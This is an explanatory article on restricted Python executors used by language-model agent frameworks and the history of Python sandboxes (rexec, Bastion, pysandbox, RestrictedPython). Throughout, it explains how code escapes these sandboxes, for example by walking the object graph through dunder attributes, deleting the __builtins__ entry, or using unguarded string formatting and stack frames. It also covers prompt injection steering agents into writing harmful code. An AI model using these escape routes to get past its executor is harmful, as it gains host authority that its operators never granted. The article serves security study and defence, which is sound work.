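# Restricted Python executors in language-model agent frameworks and their escapes

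## Why agents run Python inside their own process, and what a filter has to stop

A language-model agent is a program that sends a task to a language model, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, sends back the result, and repeats until the task is done. Developers usually build agents on a framework, a library that supplies this loop and connections to models and tools. In some frameworks, including LangChain and smolagents, the model can write its actions as Python code, which the framework runs inside its own process. Because the code may be harmful, these frameworks use a restricted Python executor, a component that runs Python code in the host program's process and uses a filter to try to block dangerous operations. The host is the program that executes the code, together with the machine and account it runs under. A sandbox escape occurs when the code does something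 on the host that the executor should have prevented.

Python once shipped with a restricted executor, rexec, which its developers disabled in 2003. Researchers have since found escapes from the executors in both LangChain and smolagents. The way Python runs code largely explains these failures, but the frameworks had real reasons to want such an executor.

### Why models write Python

One reason agents run Python is that the language models of 2022 could often set up a word problem correctly but then get the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had the model write its reasoning as a short program and left the calculation to a standard Python interpreter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.0% this way, against 65.6% when it reasoned and calculated in prose. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random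 integer of up to seven digits, Codex still solved about 61% with programs but fewer than a quarter in prose. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose reasoning was nearly identical for the small and the large numbers, which suggests that the model had understood the problem and failed at the calculation. Codex is long obsolete, but later systems still have the model write the program and an interpreter do the calculation.

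Tool use was the other reason. An agent's model conventionally requests one tool call at a time, giving the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format such as JSON, a plain-text notation for data. The framework runs each call and returns the output before the model requests the next. If the model writes Python instead, a single program can loop over fifty inputs, keep intermediate results in variables and pass the output of one tool to another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, compared the formats on 17 models, using 82 tasks that typically required several calls to several tools. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded on 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON, and with code it needed about two fewer turns on average. Several weaker commercial models also gained clearly. One version of GPT-3.5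 succeeded on 51.2% with code and 26.8% with JSON. The open-source models solved few of the tasks in any format and showed no clear benefit from code overall; their best score was 15.9%, with JSON.

Hugging Face, the company behind smolagents, cites this work as a reason for the framework's design. In *Secure code execution*, the company adds that JSON offers no obvious way to store an image that a tool has just generated, whereas Python can keep it in a variable.

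The code could run outside the framework's own process. PAL, for example, needs an interpreter, but that interpreter could be on a separate machine. Running the code locally is mainly a convenience, though a considerable one. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* describes a local executor that keeps its variables between steps and takes the developer's own tools and functions directly. Moving the code elsewhere breaks some of these connections. In smolagents 1.13.0, where local execution was the default, an agent whose code ran on a remote machine could not call a second agent from there. The framework withheld its secrets from the remote machine, so the second agent's model call lacked credentials.

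### How Python runs a piece of text

Two Python functions, eval and exec, run text as code. Eval takes an expression, which is code that produces a value, and returns that value. Exec takes statements, such as assignments, loops and function definitions, and returns nothing, so the caller has to read the results from the variables the code leaves behind.

One of the sample questions in PAL's prompts concerns Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. Asked how much she has left, a model might reply:

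```python
money = 23
spent = 5 * 3
answer = money - spent
```

The host passes these lines to exec as a string, along with an empty dictionary as the namespace, the table in which Python looks up and stores names. Python first parses the text into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree of statements and expressions that make up the program. Here the tree has three assignments, the second of which multiplies two constants. Python then compiles the tree into bytecode, the low-level instructions that CPython, the standard interpreter, executes. Real Python's *Python's eval()* explains that eval parses and compiles its input in the same way before returning a value. After the run, the host looks up "answer" in the dictionary and finds 8.

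Python also adds an entry to the dictionary, under the key `__builtins__`, that refers to the functions and types every program has without importing anything. Some of these are harmless, such as `len` and `sum`, but they also include `open`, which reads and writes files, and `__import__`, the function that import statements call. The bagel program could have used any of them, though it used none. If the host had supplied no dictionary, the code would have run in the host's current scope, with access to the variables and modules there.

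### Who might write harmful code, and what an escape gains

Hugging Face lists four ways a code-writing agent can end up running harmful code. The model may make a mistake, and the company reports cases in which a model attempted potentially dangerous code while trying to be helpful. An attacker may steer a sound model by prompt injection, which means placing text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions; an agent that browses the web can pick up such text from any page it reads. Someone may have tampered with the model itself. Finally, if the agent is open to the public, a visitor can craft a request that leads it to write harmful code.

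Hugging Face rates the risk from model error as low, and the risk from tampering as extremely low for well-known models on secure infrastructure. Prompt injection and public access deserve more weight, because an attacker can use either without controlling the model. In a system built like PAL, anyone who types a question already influences the program the model writes.

Whether a filter is adequate depends on where the code comes from. A model that makes a mistake will not search for gaps in a list of forbidden functions, but a person attacking the agent will. Real Python's *eval()* makes this distinction about a small calculator that rejects any expression containing names and also empties the built-ins. It describes the pattern as a guardrail against accidents, not a sandbox for untrusted input. A filter may therefore have gone years without an incident only because nobody has attacked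 it.

Code that escapes gets the powers of the host process. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power that code has because of the process it runs in, not because anyone granted it. The code can read and change any files the account can reach, and it can open network connections to send data out or reach other machines. Keys are an especially likely target, since an agent that calls a commercial model needs a credential for that service, often kept in the environment of the same process. Hugging Face lists file system damage, abuse of cloud resources and compromised network security among the possible consequences.

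The danger depends partly on whose machine runs the code. Ned Batchelder, a software developer who wrote a widely read warning about eval in 2012, told a reader that users who attack a desktop program can only delete their own files, whereas a web service runs code for anyone on the internet. Prompt injection makes desktop agents less safe than this suggests, because the harmful code may come from whoever wrote a page that the agent read, not from the user.

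Code can do harm without escaping the executor. Hugging Face notes that code could use a permitted imaging library to fill the disk with thousands of pictures, and a short expression with nested exponents can exhaust the machine's memory. Limits on running time and the number of operations help against such attacks, but they do little against code that needs only one forbidden call.

### Three places to put a filter

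A framework can inspect the code before running it, control the names it hands to the code, or check each operation while the code runs. Most executors combine at least two of these.

A filter can inspect either the source text or the AST before the program runs. The crudest method is to search the text for forbidden words. This fails easily, because Python allows the same operation to be written with different spacing, and a program can assemble a word from fragments while it runs. Checking the AST removes the spacing problem, since an import statement produces the same kind of node however the model typed it. But the AST doesn't contain the values that the program will produce when it runs. For example, according to the Python documentation's *Built-in functions*, getattr fetches an attribute of an object given the attribute's name as a string, so the name need not appear in the tree as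 an attribute, or even in one piece.

When the host calls eval or exec, it can limit the names available to the code. It supplies its own dictionary of built-ins, perhaps with sum and len but without open, instead of letting Python insert the usual ones. Python then raises an error when the code uses a missing name. This method takes one line, which may explain much of its appeal.

To check operations as they happen, a framework has to run the program itself. The smolagents executor walks through the AST and carries out each operation, refusing any kind that its developers have not defined. Hugging Face's *New smolagents update* explains that a later release also inspects every value an operation returns. This check can catch a dangerous module however the code got hold of it. One of Hugging Face's examples is Python's random-number module, which seems innocuous but holds a reference to the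 module for operating-system commands. The drawback is that the framework's developers now have to maintain a partial Python interpreter, and they could miss a check in any feature they add to it.

In each of these places the developers must also choose between an allow list, which names everything permitted, and a deny list, which names everything forbidden. *Eval really is dangerous* (Batchelder, 2012) calls the deny list a losing battle, since an attacker needs only one omission. An allow list fails more safely, but it still depends on the permitted items being safe. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by a researcher at the security company NCC Group, advises against extending the list of modules that smolagents lets a model import. On this view, model-written Python should stick to logic, maths, text handling and calls to tools, and developers should give the agent access to a database or the internet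 through a specific tool with its own constraints.

### Why emptying the built-ins is not enough

Removing the built-ins leaves the code with no names for opening a file or importing a module, but Python code can still reach objects without naming them.

Every Python value, even an empty string, has a reference to its class. That class refers to its parent, and the chain of parents ends at a root class from which all others descend. Each class also keeps a list of its direct subclasses, so code that starts from an empty string can go up to the root and then down to every class loaded in the process. From a class it can reach the class's functions, and from a function it can reach the module that defined it and everything that module has imported. These references form the object graph. Python exposes much of it through dunder attributes, which have double underscores around their names. Reading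 an attribute is part of the language's grammar and does not depend on any built-in function, so emptying the dictionary of built-ins does not block this route.

Batchelder used this to crash CPython without any built-ins. His expression searched the loaded classes for the types that represent compiled code and functions, built a function from meaningless bytecode, and called it. The ability to build a function from arbitrary bytecode is more serious than the crash itself. He later added a shorter route that recovers the original built-ins through a class in the standard library. The classes an attacker can find depend on what the host has already loaded, and an agent framework has usually loaded many, including those in its network clients and data libraries.

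Checking code before running it does not necessarily close the gap. The evaluator in Real Python's *Security Risks* compiles the expression, compares the names in the compiled code with an allow list, and only then runs it with the built-ins emptied. Batchelder's crash still gets through because Python compiles a nested function as a separate piece of code with its own list of names, and the evaluator checks only the outer list.

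In 2012 Batchelder tentatively guessed that excluding every double underscore might be enough. A reader objected that code could join single underscores together and pass the result to a second eval. Another replied that with the built-ins removed there is no second eval to call, and the first conceded the point. The two measures, banning double underscores and removing the built-ins, therefore depend on each other. But an agent framework has to give some functions back so that the model can write useful programs, and any of them may restore the access that the underscore rule blocked.

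Python's maintainers do not treat this as a bug in eval. When someone reported a security hole in the function, Heimes (2020) replied in *security hole in eval()* that eval is not guaranteed to keep code from reaching the default built-ins by other means, and that developers had discussed the behaviour at length for a decade. An earlier version of the Python documentation, covering changes up to Python 3.13, could have misled developers because it presented a custom dictionary as the way to control which built-ins the code could use. The current documentation states that overriding the built-ins "is not a security mechanism", because the executed code can still access all of them.

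Python has one much safer function, literal_eval, which accepts only literal values such as numbers, strings and lists. It would reject the first line of the bagel program, and it cannot multiply five by three. The restricted executors in agent frameworks are all meant to allow more than literal_eval but less than full Python.

### How public records describe the flaws

Most escapes from these executors appear in a public catalogue under a CVE number. The catalogue has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, and partner organisations around the world assign the numbers and publish the records, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. A record usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For current versions of CVSS, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores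 from 9.0 as critical.

A CVE number reliably identifies a flaw, but the severity score attached to it is a judgement. CVE-2025-5120 is an escape from the smolagents executor that leads to remote code execution (RCE), meaning an outsider can run code of their choice on the machine. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* lists version 1.14.0 as affected and version 1.17.0 as the fix. OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, scores the flaw 7.6 (high) in *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) and 9.9 (critical) in *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026). Both entries give the same ratings for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. They differ on whether a user has to take part in the attack and whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, both of which depend heavily on how the agent is deployed.

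NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, used to add its own score to every record, even when the organisation that submitted the flaw had already provided one. It no longer does so routinely, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (April 2026), but anyone can still request a score by email.

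## rexec and Bastion: Python's own restricted execution and its withdrawal

Programmers wanted to run strangers' Python code long before language models wrote any. In August 1994, Andrew Kuchling's *A secure version of Python* discussed a proposal to fetch Python programs over the web and execute them. Kuchling, who later helped develop Python, hoped a secure version would protect him from both attackers and his own mistakes. Grail, a web browser written in Python, later ran applets, which were small Python programs loaded from the web. For such uses, Python's standard library included the modules rexec, which ran untrusted code, and Bastion, which gave that code limited access to the host program's objects.

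### The supervisor and the padded cell

*Restricted Execution*, a chapter of Python's old library manual, describes trusted code as a supervisor that creates a "padded cell" with limited permissions and runs untrusted code inside it. Code in a cell can create further cells, but never one with more privileges than its own. It uses ordinary Python names, but the supervisor may have changed what they do. For example, `open` may raise an error when the code tries to write to a file. The chapter uses the term "restricted execution" rather than "safe Python" because true safety is hard to define.

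In practice, the host created an object of the class RExec and called its methods `r_exec` and `r_eval` in place of exec and eval. A third method, `r_import`, handled the import statements of the code in the cell. If the bagel program from the previous section were stored as a string named `program`, a host running Python 2.1 could have written:

```python
cell = rexec.RExec()
cell.r_exec(program)
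answer = cell.r_eval("answer")
```

Both calls use the same namespace, so the last line returns the 8 that the program computed.

Python's *rexec* describes a default policy that combined a deny list with allow lists. The deny list withheld the built-ins `open`, `reload` and `__import__`. One allow list named 18 built-in modules that the code could import, including those for mathematics and time, and shorter ones named the parts of the operating-system and interpreter modules it could use. By default, a substitute for `open` let the code read any file but write none. A host could change any of these rules by defining a subclass of RExec.

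Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, later wrote that rexec broadly followed the principle of forbidding dangerous things by default, but listed the unsafe built-ins instead of the safe ones "for convenience". The manual's justification was that most built-ins are harmless and that the developers would add any new dangerous ones to the list. The policy therefore depended on the developers remembering to update the list whenever Python gained a dangerous one.

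### What the interpreter hid

Lists of names could not have contained the code on their own, because code could follow references from one object to another, so the interpreter also helped enforce the restrictions. It treated running code as restricted whenever the `__builtins__` entry in the code's namespace referred to anything other than the standard built-ins, such as the reduced set that rexec supplied.

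In restricted mode, the interpreter prevented code from changing classes and withheld certain attributes. These included `func_globals`, which leads from a function to all the variables of the module that defined it, and the `__dict__` of classes and their instances, the table that holds their attributes. Van Rossum pointed out that reading a function's module variables gives the code the unrestricted `open`. He thought the real difficulty was that access that seems harmless can grant harmful access.

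Restricted mode was built into the interpreter and could be used without the rexec module. Van Rossum (2003), in *Capabilities in Python*, noted that the security proxies of Zope, a web application system, used it this way.

Bastion gave restricted code limited access to objects that it needed but could not safely have in full. *Allowing Access to Unrestricted Objects*, from an old guide to restricted execution, gives the example of an applet that has to read some attributes of the browser displaying it. The host passed the browser object to Bastion, which returned a stand-in for the applet to use. Whenever the applet requested an attribute, the stand-in passed the attribute's name to a filter function. If the filter accepted the name, the applet received the attribute; otherwise Python raised an error. According to Python's *Bastion*, the default filter rejected names that began with an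 underscore. The stand-in exposed the original object's methods but not its stored data, according to the module's description, reproduced in Vega Strike's *Bastion Namespace Reference*. Hosts always had to combine Bastion with rexec because the stand-in was itself a Python object, and only restricted mode prevented the code from reading its internals.

### The entry that code could delete

On 4 July 2002, Eric Jacobs described in Python bug report 577530 how to bypass every restriction. Restricted code could delete the `__builtins__` entry from its own namespace. When the host next ran code in that namespace, Python replaced the missing entry with the host's unrestricted built-ins and therefore treated the code as trusted. Jacobs called it a design error to base the restrictions on an object that the restricted code could modify.

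Troels Therkelsen found the same flaw in August and posted it to a public newsgroup. When he asked the cell for the standard output stream, which was not among the permitted names, Python refused. After he deleted the entry, the same request succeeded. Therkelsen added that he really needed rexec. Samuele Pedroni forwarded the post to python-dev, the Python developers' mailing list, in *Security hole in rexec?* (2002). Pedroni worked on Jython, a version of Python that runs on Java and whose developers had never tried to support rexec. He found the flaw in Python 1.5.2, a release from 1999, as well, which suggested to him that few people had used rexec seriously, let alone attacked it.

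Van Rossum had already considered a patch that restored the entry at the start of each call. On 17 August he doubted that this was enough, because a program might delete the entry and import a forbidden module within a single call. He worried that distributing the patch to older versions would give people a false sense of security, and said the message to get out was "don't trust rexec". He repeated the advice on the mailing list ten days later.

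A correspondent objected that van Rossum was giving developers this warning while the public manual implied the opposite. The manual detailed lesser problems, such as code that used up memory or shut down the interpreter, so a reader would conclude that nothing worse was possible. The correspondent drafted a warning that rexec had known vulnerabilities and was unfit for "production ready" security. Van Rossum (2002), in *Security hole in rexec?*, agreed that the manual should include it.

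In September he applied the patch after all. In the log message for revision 1.41 of *rexec.py* (2002), he described the module as safer than before but still not safe. The patch blocked the route that Jacobs had reported but kept the design he had criticised, in which the restrictions depended on an entry in a dictionary that the restricted code could alter.

### How new-style classes widened the holes

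Python 2.2, released in December 2001, had created a larger problem. Earlier versions kept built-in types, such as numbers and files, separate from the classes that programmers wrote. Version 2.2 began to unify them by introducing new-style classes, which let programmers extend built-in types, for example. The developers made this change for reasons unrelated to restricted execution.

On 14 December 2002, in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, Pedroni reported that he had defined an old-style class inside an rexec cell and tried to set one of its attributes. The assignment failed because classes were read-only in restricted mode, but it succeeded when he repeated the test with a new-style class. Two days later he explained that Python hid the attribute table of old-style classes and stopped restricted code from changing an object's class, but made essentially none of these checks for new-style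 classes.

The developers had built the checks into the old kind of class, and nobody had built them into the new kind. This had several effects:

- Restricted code could alter any new-style class that the host passed to it, including one that the host itself relied on. Van Rossum noted that this hole would stay open for anyone running untrusted code in restricted mode, with or without the rexec module. Built-in types could not be modified, which he thought kept the hole from being much bigger.
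- An object could lead to the power to make more objects like it. In Python 2.2 and later, code can take the type of an existing object and use it to create another. A reply in *recec & Bastion ?* (2007) gives files as the example: code could get around the rule that files were read-only, because it no longer needed the supervisor's version of `open`.
- Python 2.2 also introduced descriptors, objects that determine what happens when a program reads or sets an attribute. Jeremy Hylton (2003), in *rexec.py unuseable*, wrote that untrusted code could use descriptors to make the trusted interpreter run its code without restriction. In his view it would be really difficult to reconcile new-style classes with rexec.

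In each case the restriction had relied on code being unable to reach some object or operation that the new classes made accessible. To prevent this, developers would have had to consider rexec every time they added a feature to the core language.

### Van Rossum's reasons for giving up

When Pedroni reported his test, van Rossum replied that a fix would probably be simple, but that he was increasingly inclined to remove rexec because it was "never going to be safe". Another developer, Gustavo Niemeyer, asked whether he meant the module or all of restricted execution. Van Rossum (2002) answered in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?* that he meant both.

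His first concern was that, unless the developers put vastly more effort into reviewing and testing these features, somebody would believe they were secure, use them to protect real data, and suffer a break-in. The more the project advertised the features, the worse this would be. He also doubted that review could ever find every hole, since people were still finding them in Java's security features, which had received far more scrutiny than Python's. Finally, he expected the core language to keep changing too quickly for the team to fix security problems faster than new code created them. He suggested that anyone who wanted a secure Python start a separate project.

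Niemeyer (2002) accepted the comparison with Java but was more hopeful about the language. The problems he had seen came from major changes, such as the unification of types and classes, and he expected these to be rare. He proposed keeping the interpreter's restricted mode while dropping the module built on it, so that a secure environment could develop in parallel. He also suggested putting a machine on the web for people to attack, with a hall of fame for those who broke in and explained how.

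Van Rossum replied, "Every change is a potential security hole." He thought that somebody had already set up a machine as a public challenge and that attackers had broken into it. The flaw Jacobs reported also counts against Niemeyer's diagnosis, since it was present in Python 1.5.2, well before the unification. But Niemeyer was right that the unification had made matters much worse. On 17 December, Niemeyer accepted the argument that fixing individual flaws is a waste of time if the developers never expect to fix the last one.

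Kuchling withdrew his guide to restricted execution the same day. He replaced it with a notice that nobody had ever exhaustively audited rexec or updated it for new-style classes (*Remove rexec howto*, Kuchling, 2005).

### The modules disabled

On 6 January 2003 van Rossum disabled both modules, with log messages that each begin with the word "Sabotage". In revision 1.47 of *rexec.py* (2003) he added a line that raises an error when a program tries to create an RExec object, with the message that the code is not secure in Python 2.2 and 2.3. He added the same line to Bastion in revision 1.7 of *Bastion.py* (2003).

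Van Rossum (2003) announced the decision to users that day in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*. He wrote that older versions of Python had known security problems, but that those in Python 2.2 were "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through". He said the project lacked the resources to fix the problems, so it would disable both modules in the next alpha version of Python 2.3 and in version 2.2.3. He urged anyone who relied on the modules for protection against anonymously submitted code to stop immediately.

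The developers kept the documentation to help people read old code, and removed rexec and Bastion in Python 3. That left restricted execution to other projects, such as pysandbox and RestrictedPython.

Martin von Löwis defended rexec's approach, arguing that it was straightforward and could in principle impose any restriction on what code may do, so anyone who took up the work should improve it. Kevin Jacobs (2003), in *Whither rexec?*, partly agreed but called rexec brittle, because problems had kept appearing even before Python 2.2. He added that the set of objects code can reach from a given starting point can be very large and hard to compute. This is a serious obstacle to von Löwis's proposal, since a developer cannot decide what to restrict without knowing what the code can reach.

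### Users without a replacement

Within two days of the announcement, two users wrote to Kuchling for details, both sounding "a bit desperate for alternatives". In a message quoted by Marc-André Lemburg in *Whither rexec?* (2003), Kuchling suggested running untrusted code in a chroot jail, which confines a Unix process to one part of the file system. This would not help programs that used Bastion, because code in a separate process cannot directly use the host's objects. Their developers might have to redesign the whole application so that the jailed code communicated with it through a network-style connection. Kuchling thought such a redesign was probably a good idea anyway for applications that ran untrusted code. For people with only a few objects to protect, Lemburg mentioned his company's extension, which controlled access to objects method by method.

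Luke Leighton (2003), in *rexec.py unuseable*, asked the developers to restore the Python 2.0 version of rexec, which in his experience had worked perfectly. He had written a system that stored Python scripts in a database and ran them to manage remote servers, and it depended entirely on rexec. Skip Montanaro (2003) replied that, as he understood it, rexec had been broken in 2.0 as well, and later changes had only made the flaws easier to exploit.

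Leighton compared rexec to C++'s "protected" label, which marks parts of a program that other code should leave alone. The label helps cooperating programmers avoid mistakes, and rexec may well have been adequate for that. But if van Rossum had offered rexec for that purpose, some users would have relied on it to stop attackers.

Users also asked why nobody was building a successor. John Lee (2003), in *Replacing rexec*, doubted that the known flaws were insurmountable and thought there were too few people to write the code and examine it well enough to justify trusting it. Michael Hudson (2003) thought some of the developers were interested but none had the time, and added that a 90% solution is of little use in security.

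### PL/Python loses its trusted status

The loss of rexec had a clear effect on the PostgreSQL database. PostgreSQL lets users write functions in several languages and runs them inside the database server. It calls a language trusted if the language restricts what these functions can do, so that ordinary users can safely write them. Only a superuser, who has full rights over the database, can create functions in an untrusted language.

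According to PostgreSQL's *PL/Python*, early versions offered Python only as a trusted language. The server ran each function under Python's restricted execution, blocked all opening of files, and allowed imports only from a fixed list. *Restricted Environment*, a page of the same manual, lists 25 modules, mostly for mathematics, text and data formats. This policy was stricter than rexec's default but used the same mechanism.

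In May 2003, Sean Reifschneider warned PostgreSQL's developers in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+* that Python was about to ship without a working rexec. He added that the existing flaws might already let database users act on the machine with all the rights of the server's account. Tom Lane, one of PostgreSQL's leading developers, asked, "Is no substitute solution being offered?" Making PL/Python untrusted would make it much less useful, since few administrators would want to give their users superuser rights.

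Van Rossum (2003) replied to Lane that some people hoped to repair rexec eventually, but nobody had volunteered, and a repair would mean rethinking the security of everything in the new class system. He wrote that administrators who would not give their users superuser rights should not trust rexec either, at least from Python 2.2 on. He regretted this but would rather admit that Python had no secure restricted mode than let attackers in through the holes. He mentioned going back to Python 2.1.3 as an option, although his January announcement had warned of problems in older versions too.

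Lane accepted the answer, and in June Kevin Jacobs supplied a patch that removed the rexec code. In *PlPython*, a thread led by Lane, Hannu Krosing then proposed keeping a trusted PL/Python for sites that ran it on Python 1.5, where he believed rexec was sound. Gerhard Häring disagreed. He had asked on a Python forum whether returning to Python 2.1 would make rexec safe again, and von Löwis had told him that it probably would not. Häring argued that a restricted environment is either absolutely safe or not safe, and that anyone who relied on a leaky one was fooling themselves. Lane then found that one of the known flaws existed in Python 1.5 too, and Krosing dropped the idea, asking only that nobody add a workaround to pretend that the language was still trusted.

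The developers also debated the name. Lane wanted to call the untrusted version "plpythonu" so that administrators would notice the change. He feared that if the old name remained beside the new one, they might assume the old one was still safe. He made the change on 30 June 2003, and it reached users in PostgreSQL 7.4, released on 17 November according to the PostgreSQL *Release Notes*.

The practical loss may have been smaller than Lane first feared. Häring doubted that untrusted users wrote PL/Python functions, and Tilo Schwarz, who worked in a group of trusted users, had been waiting for an untrusted version so that functions could read and write files. But database administrators could no longer let ordinary users write Python functions. According to the manual for version 7.4 and later, a trusted variant might return if Python gained a new secure execution mechanism. PostgreSQL still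 offers Python only as an untrusted language, and its current manual includes the same condition for a trusted variant.

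## After rexec: pysandbox and RestrictedPython

After Python's developers gave up on rexec, other programmers kept trying to restrict code inside CPython. Victor Stinner's pysandbox left the language largely as it was and hid the dangerous parts of the interpreter from untrusted code, but Stinner abandoned it after three years. RestrictedPython, which comes from the Zope web framework, rewrites code before running it so that the host can check each access to an object. Its maintainers still release new versions.

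### Tav's challenge

In February 2009 a developer known as Tav published a small module called safelite.py and invited Python's developers to break it (Tav, 2009, *Challenge*). Tav wanted to convince them that a restricted mode was still possible. The module let players read files, and to win they had to write one. Crashing Python or exhausting the machine's resources did not count. Tav offered the first winner dinner and drinks.

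Less than an hour and a half later, Tav conceded to Stinner, who had created a file with the help of `reload`. This built-in loads a module again, and rexec had withheld it. Tav posted a version without `reload`, and another player broke in that night. As Tav acknowledged, safelite.py passed a real file object to the built-in `isinstance`, so the player replaced `isinstance` with a different function and received the object.

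### Three years of pysandbox

Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, recalls that despite the quick defeat he thought Tav had found something interesting, and he added further protections to the design. He published pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. As Stinner (2011) explained in *Python jails*, it ran untrusted code in a new, empty namespace, with an allow list for built-ins and a deny list for object attributes. The deny list was meant to keep code from exploring the object graph.

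A chat bot on a French Python channel ran visitors' code in pysandbox, and most of its users were looking for holes. The first was found three months after the release. Code could modify the dictionary of built-ins, the same weak point as in rexec, and so tamper with the sandbox's own functions. Stinner wanted to replace the dictionary with a custom type, but CPython required a real dictionary, so he blocked the common operations that change one, including deleting an entry. The fix was incomplete because code could still change the dictionary through its initialisation method.

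In 2013 a security challenge targeted pysandbox, and players found two more flaws in less than a day:

- The built-in `compile` turns source text into bytecode. When it met a syntax error, Python displayed the faulty line in the error report. Code could use this to read any file on the disk, one line at a time.
- An error also produces a traceback, an object that records where the error happened. From there code could reach the stack frames, which are Python's records of the function calls in progress, and follow them back to the host's variables.

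Stinner fixed both, but the first convinced him that the design was wrong. Hiding `open` achieves little if an unrelated function can read files. A security product should also be small enough to audit, but pysandbox depended on the whole core of Python. Two directories of Python 3.4's source alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. Three years later, he made the same point to a developer who had issued a similar challenge, noting that giving code only the string type exposes about 20,000 lines of C (quoted in D'Aprano, 2016, *Challenge*).

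Stinner blocked the `compile` function, so that flaw alone does not prove that CPython cannot be restricted. He conceded that enough work might produce enough protections. His other objection was that the result was unusable. Programs in pysandbox could not delete a dictionary entry, and hosts could not pass in arbitrary objects. Developers could not switch off individual protections, because security required all of them. Stinner thought pysandbox was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`.

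Victor Stinner began a redesign of pysandbox that ran the untrusted code in a separate process, mainly so that a crash would not bring down the whole application. But the host then had to serialize every object it shared with that process. He eventually recommended putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox.

Stinner had hoped to add pysandbox to CPython, and several companies had asked him about using it on their websites. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Tismer, 2013) quotes a message in which Guido van Rossum called Stinner's admission of defeat "courageous" and said that people need to publish negative results.

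### How RestrictedPython rewrites code

RestrictedPython has been a separate project since 2007, with Zope releases going back further. It parses the source into an AST, replaces certain operations with function calls, and compiles the altered tree into ordinary bytecode. Suppose a program records how much money Olivia has left after buying five bagels:

```python
order["left"] = order["money"] - 5 * bagel.price
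```

After rewriting, the line is equivalent to this:

```python
_write_(order)["left"] = _getitem_(order, "money") - 5 * _getattr_(bagel, "price")
```

The host supplies the three new functions, known as guards. `_getattr_` receives an object and the name of an attribute, and either returns the attribute or raises an error. `_getitem_` does the same for items in a dictionary or list. `_write_` controls whether the code may change an object. Since the guards run while the program runs, they receive the actual objects and names.

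The scheme fails if code can define its own `_getattr_`, so RestrictedPython rejects names that begin with an underscore, which also excludes dunder attributes. The host also chooses the built-ins. The set that the project supplies has no `__import__` function, so import statements fail.

Zope Foundation's *RestrictedPython* (2026) describes the package as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". A host can use it to build a trusted environment, but the security of that environment depends largely on what the host allows into it. Agenta, an open-source platform for developing language-model applications, used RestrictedPython to run evaluation code written by its users. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-27952 Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape*, Agenta put the numerical library numpy on its allow list, which made remote code execution possible.

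### Features that bypassed the guards

A guard can only check an operation that appears in the rewritten code. If Python looks up an attribute internally while doing something else, the guard never runs. This caused several of the six RestrictedPython vulnerabilities in GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a public collection of CVE records.

| CVE | Published | CVSS | Feature involved | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
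| CVE-2023-37271 | July 2023 | 8.4 | Stack frames of generators | 5.3 and 6.1 |
| CVE-2023-41039 | August 2023 | 8.3 | String formatting | 5.4 and 6.2 |
| CVE-2024-47532 | September 2024 | 6.5 | Objects attached to errors | 7.3 |
| CVE-2025-22153 | January 2025 | 7.9 | The `except*` syntax | 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-55830 | July 2026 | 8.3 | Positional-only parameters | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-76825 | September 2026 | 8.4 | String formatting, through `string.Formatter` | 8.4 |

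A generator produces values one at a time, so Python must keep its stack frame between values. RestrictedPython did not check access to frames, so code could start from a generator's frame and walk back beyond the point where the host had called RestrictedPython, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-37271 Detail*. The maintainers then forbade the attributes that expose such internals. Ten years earlier, code had escaped pysandbox through the same weakness, using a traceback instead of a generator.

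A string-formatting template such as `"{bagel.price}"` can contain an attribute name. When Python fills in the template, it fetches the attribute without calling `_getattr_`. OSV's *GHSA-xjw2-6jm9-rf67* (2023) explains that anyone who controlled the template could read every object reachable from those the code already had. The flaw affected all known versions. The fix blocked the formatting methods, but it did not protect hosts whose import rules gave code the standard `string` module. That module's `Formatter` class does the same unguarded lookups, so the maintainers issued another fix in 2026.

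When code tries to access an attribute that does not exist, Python raises an `AttributeError` that carries a reference to the object. Restricted code could use this reference with the `string` module to obtain protected information. Python added the reference in version 3.10, but RestrictedPython's maintainers found nothing that required action when they audited that version's changes in 2021.

Python 3.11 added the `except*` syntax for handling several errors at once, and RestrictedPython allowed it from November 2022. A bug in CPython could make the interpreter treat one type of object as another when it ran this syntax. No guard could have prevented this, because the bug was in the interpreter itself. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026), the maintainers thought that Python should fix the bug, but they also removed `except*` from RestrictedPython, where they saw little use for it.

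Python functions can have positional-only parameters, which callers fill by position and never by name. RestrictedPython checked every other kind of parameter for forbidden names but did not check these. Code could therefore give a positional-only parameter the same name as a guard, and the parameter would replace the guard inside that function. GitLab notes that an attacker could extend this to remote code execution if the host also handled the code's objects unsafely. The fix applies the existing check to positional-only parameters.

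### How far maintenance has kept up

New Python features account for about half of this record. Positional-only parameters, `except*` and the reference attached to errors all arrived in Python 3.8 or later. Generators and string formatting are much older, and their flaws had gone unreported.

New syntax stays forbidden in RestrictedPython until the maintainers allow it. They permitted the `...` placeholder in May 2019, withdrew it four months later because they were unsure of its effect on security, and permitted it again only in 2026. They are also cautious about new versions of Python. Zope Foundation's *restrictedpython 8.1* (2025) records a pre-release for Python 3.14 in March 2025, marked as unaudited, and a full release in October.

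This caution works best when Python adds a new kind of statement. The reference attached to errors needed no new syntax, and positional-only parameters extended function definitions, which RestrictedPython already allowed. Both therefore became available without the maintainers' approval. The gap in the parameter check lasted more than five years after the project added support for Python 3.8.

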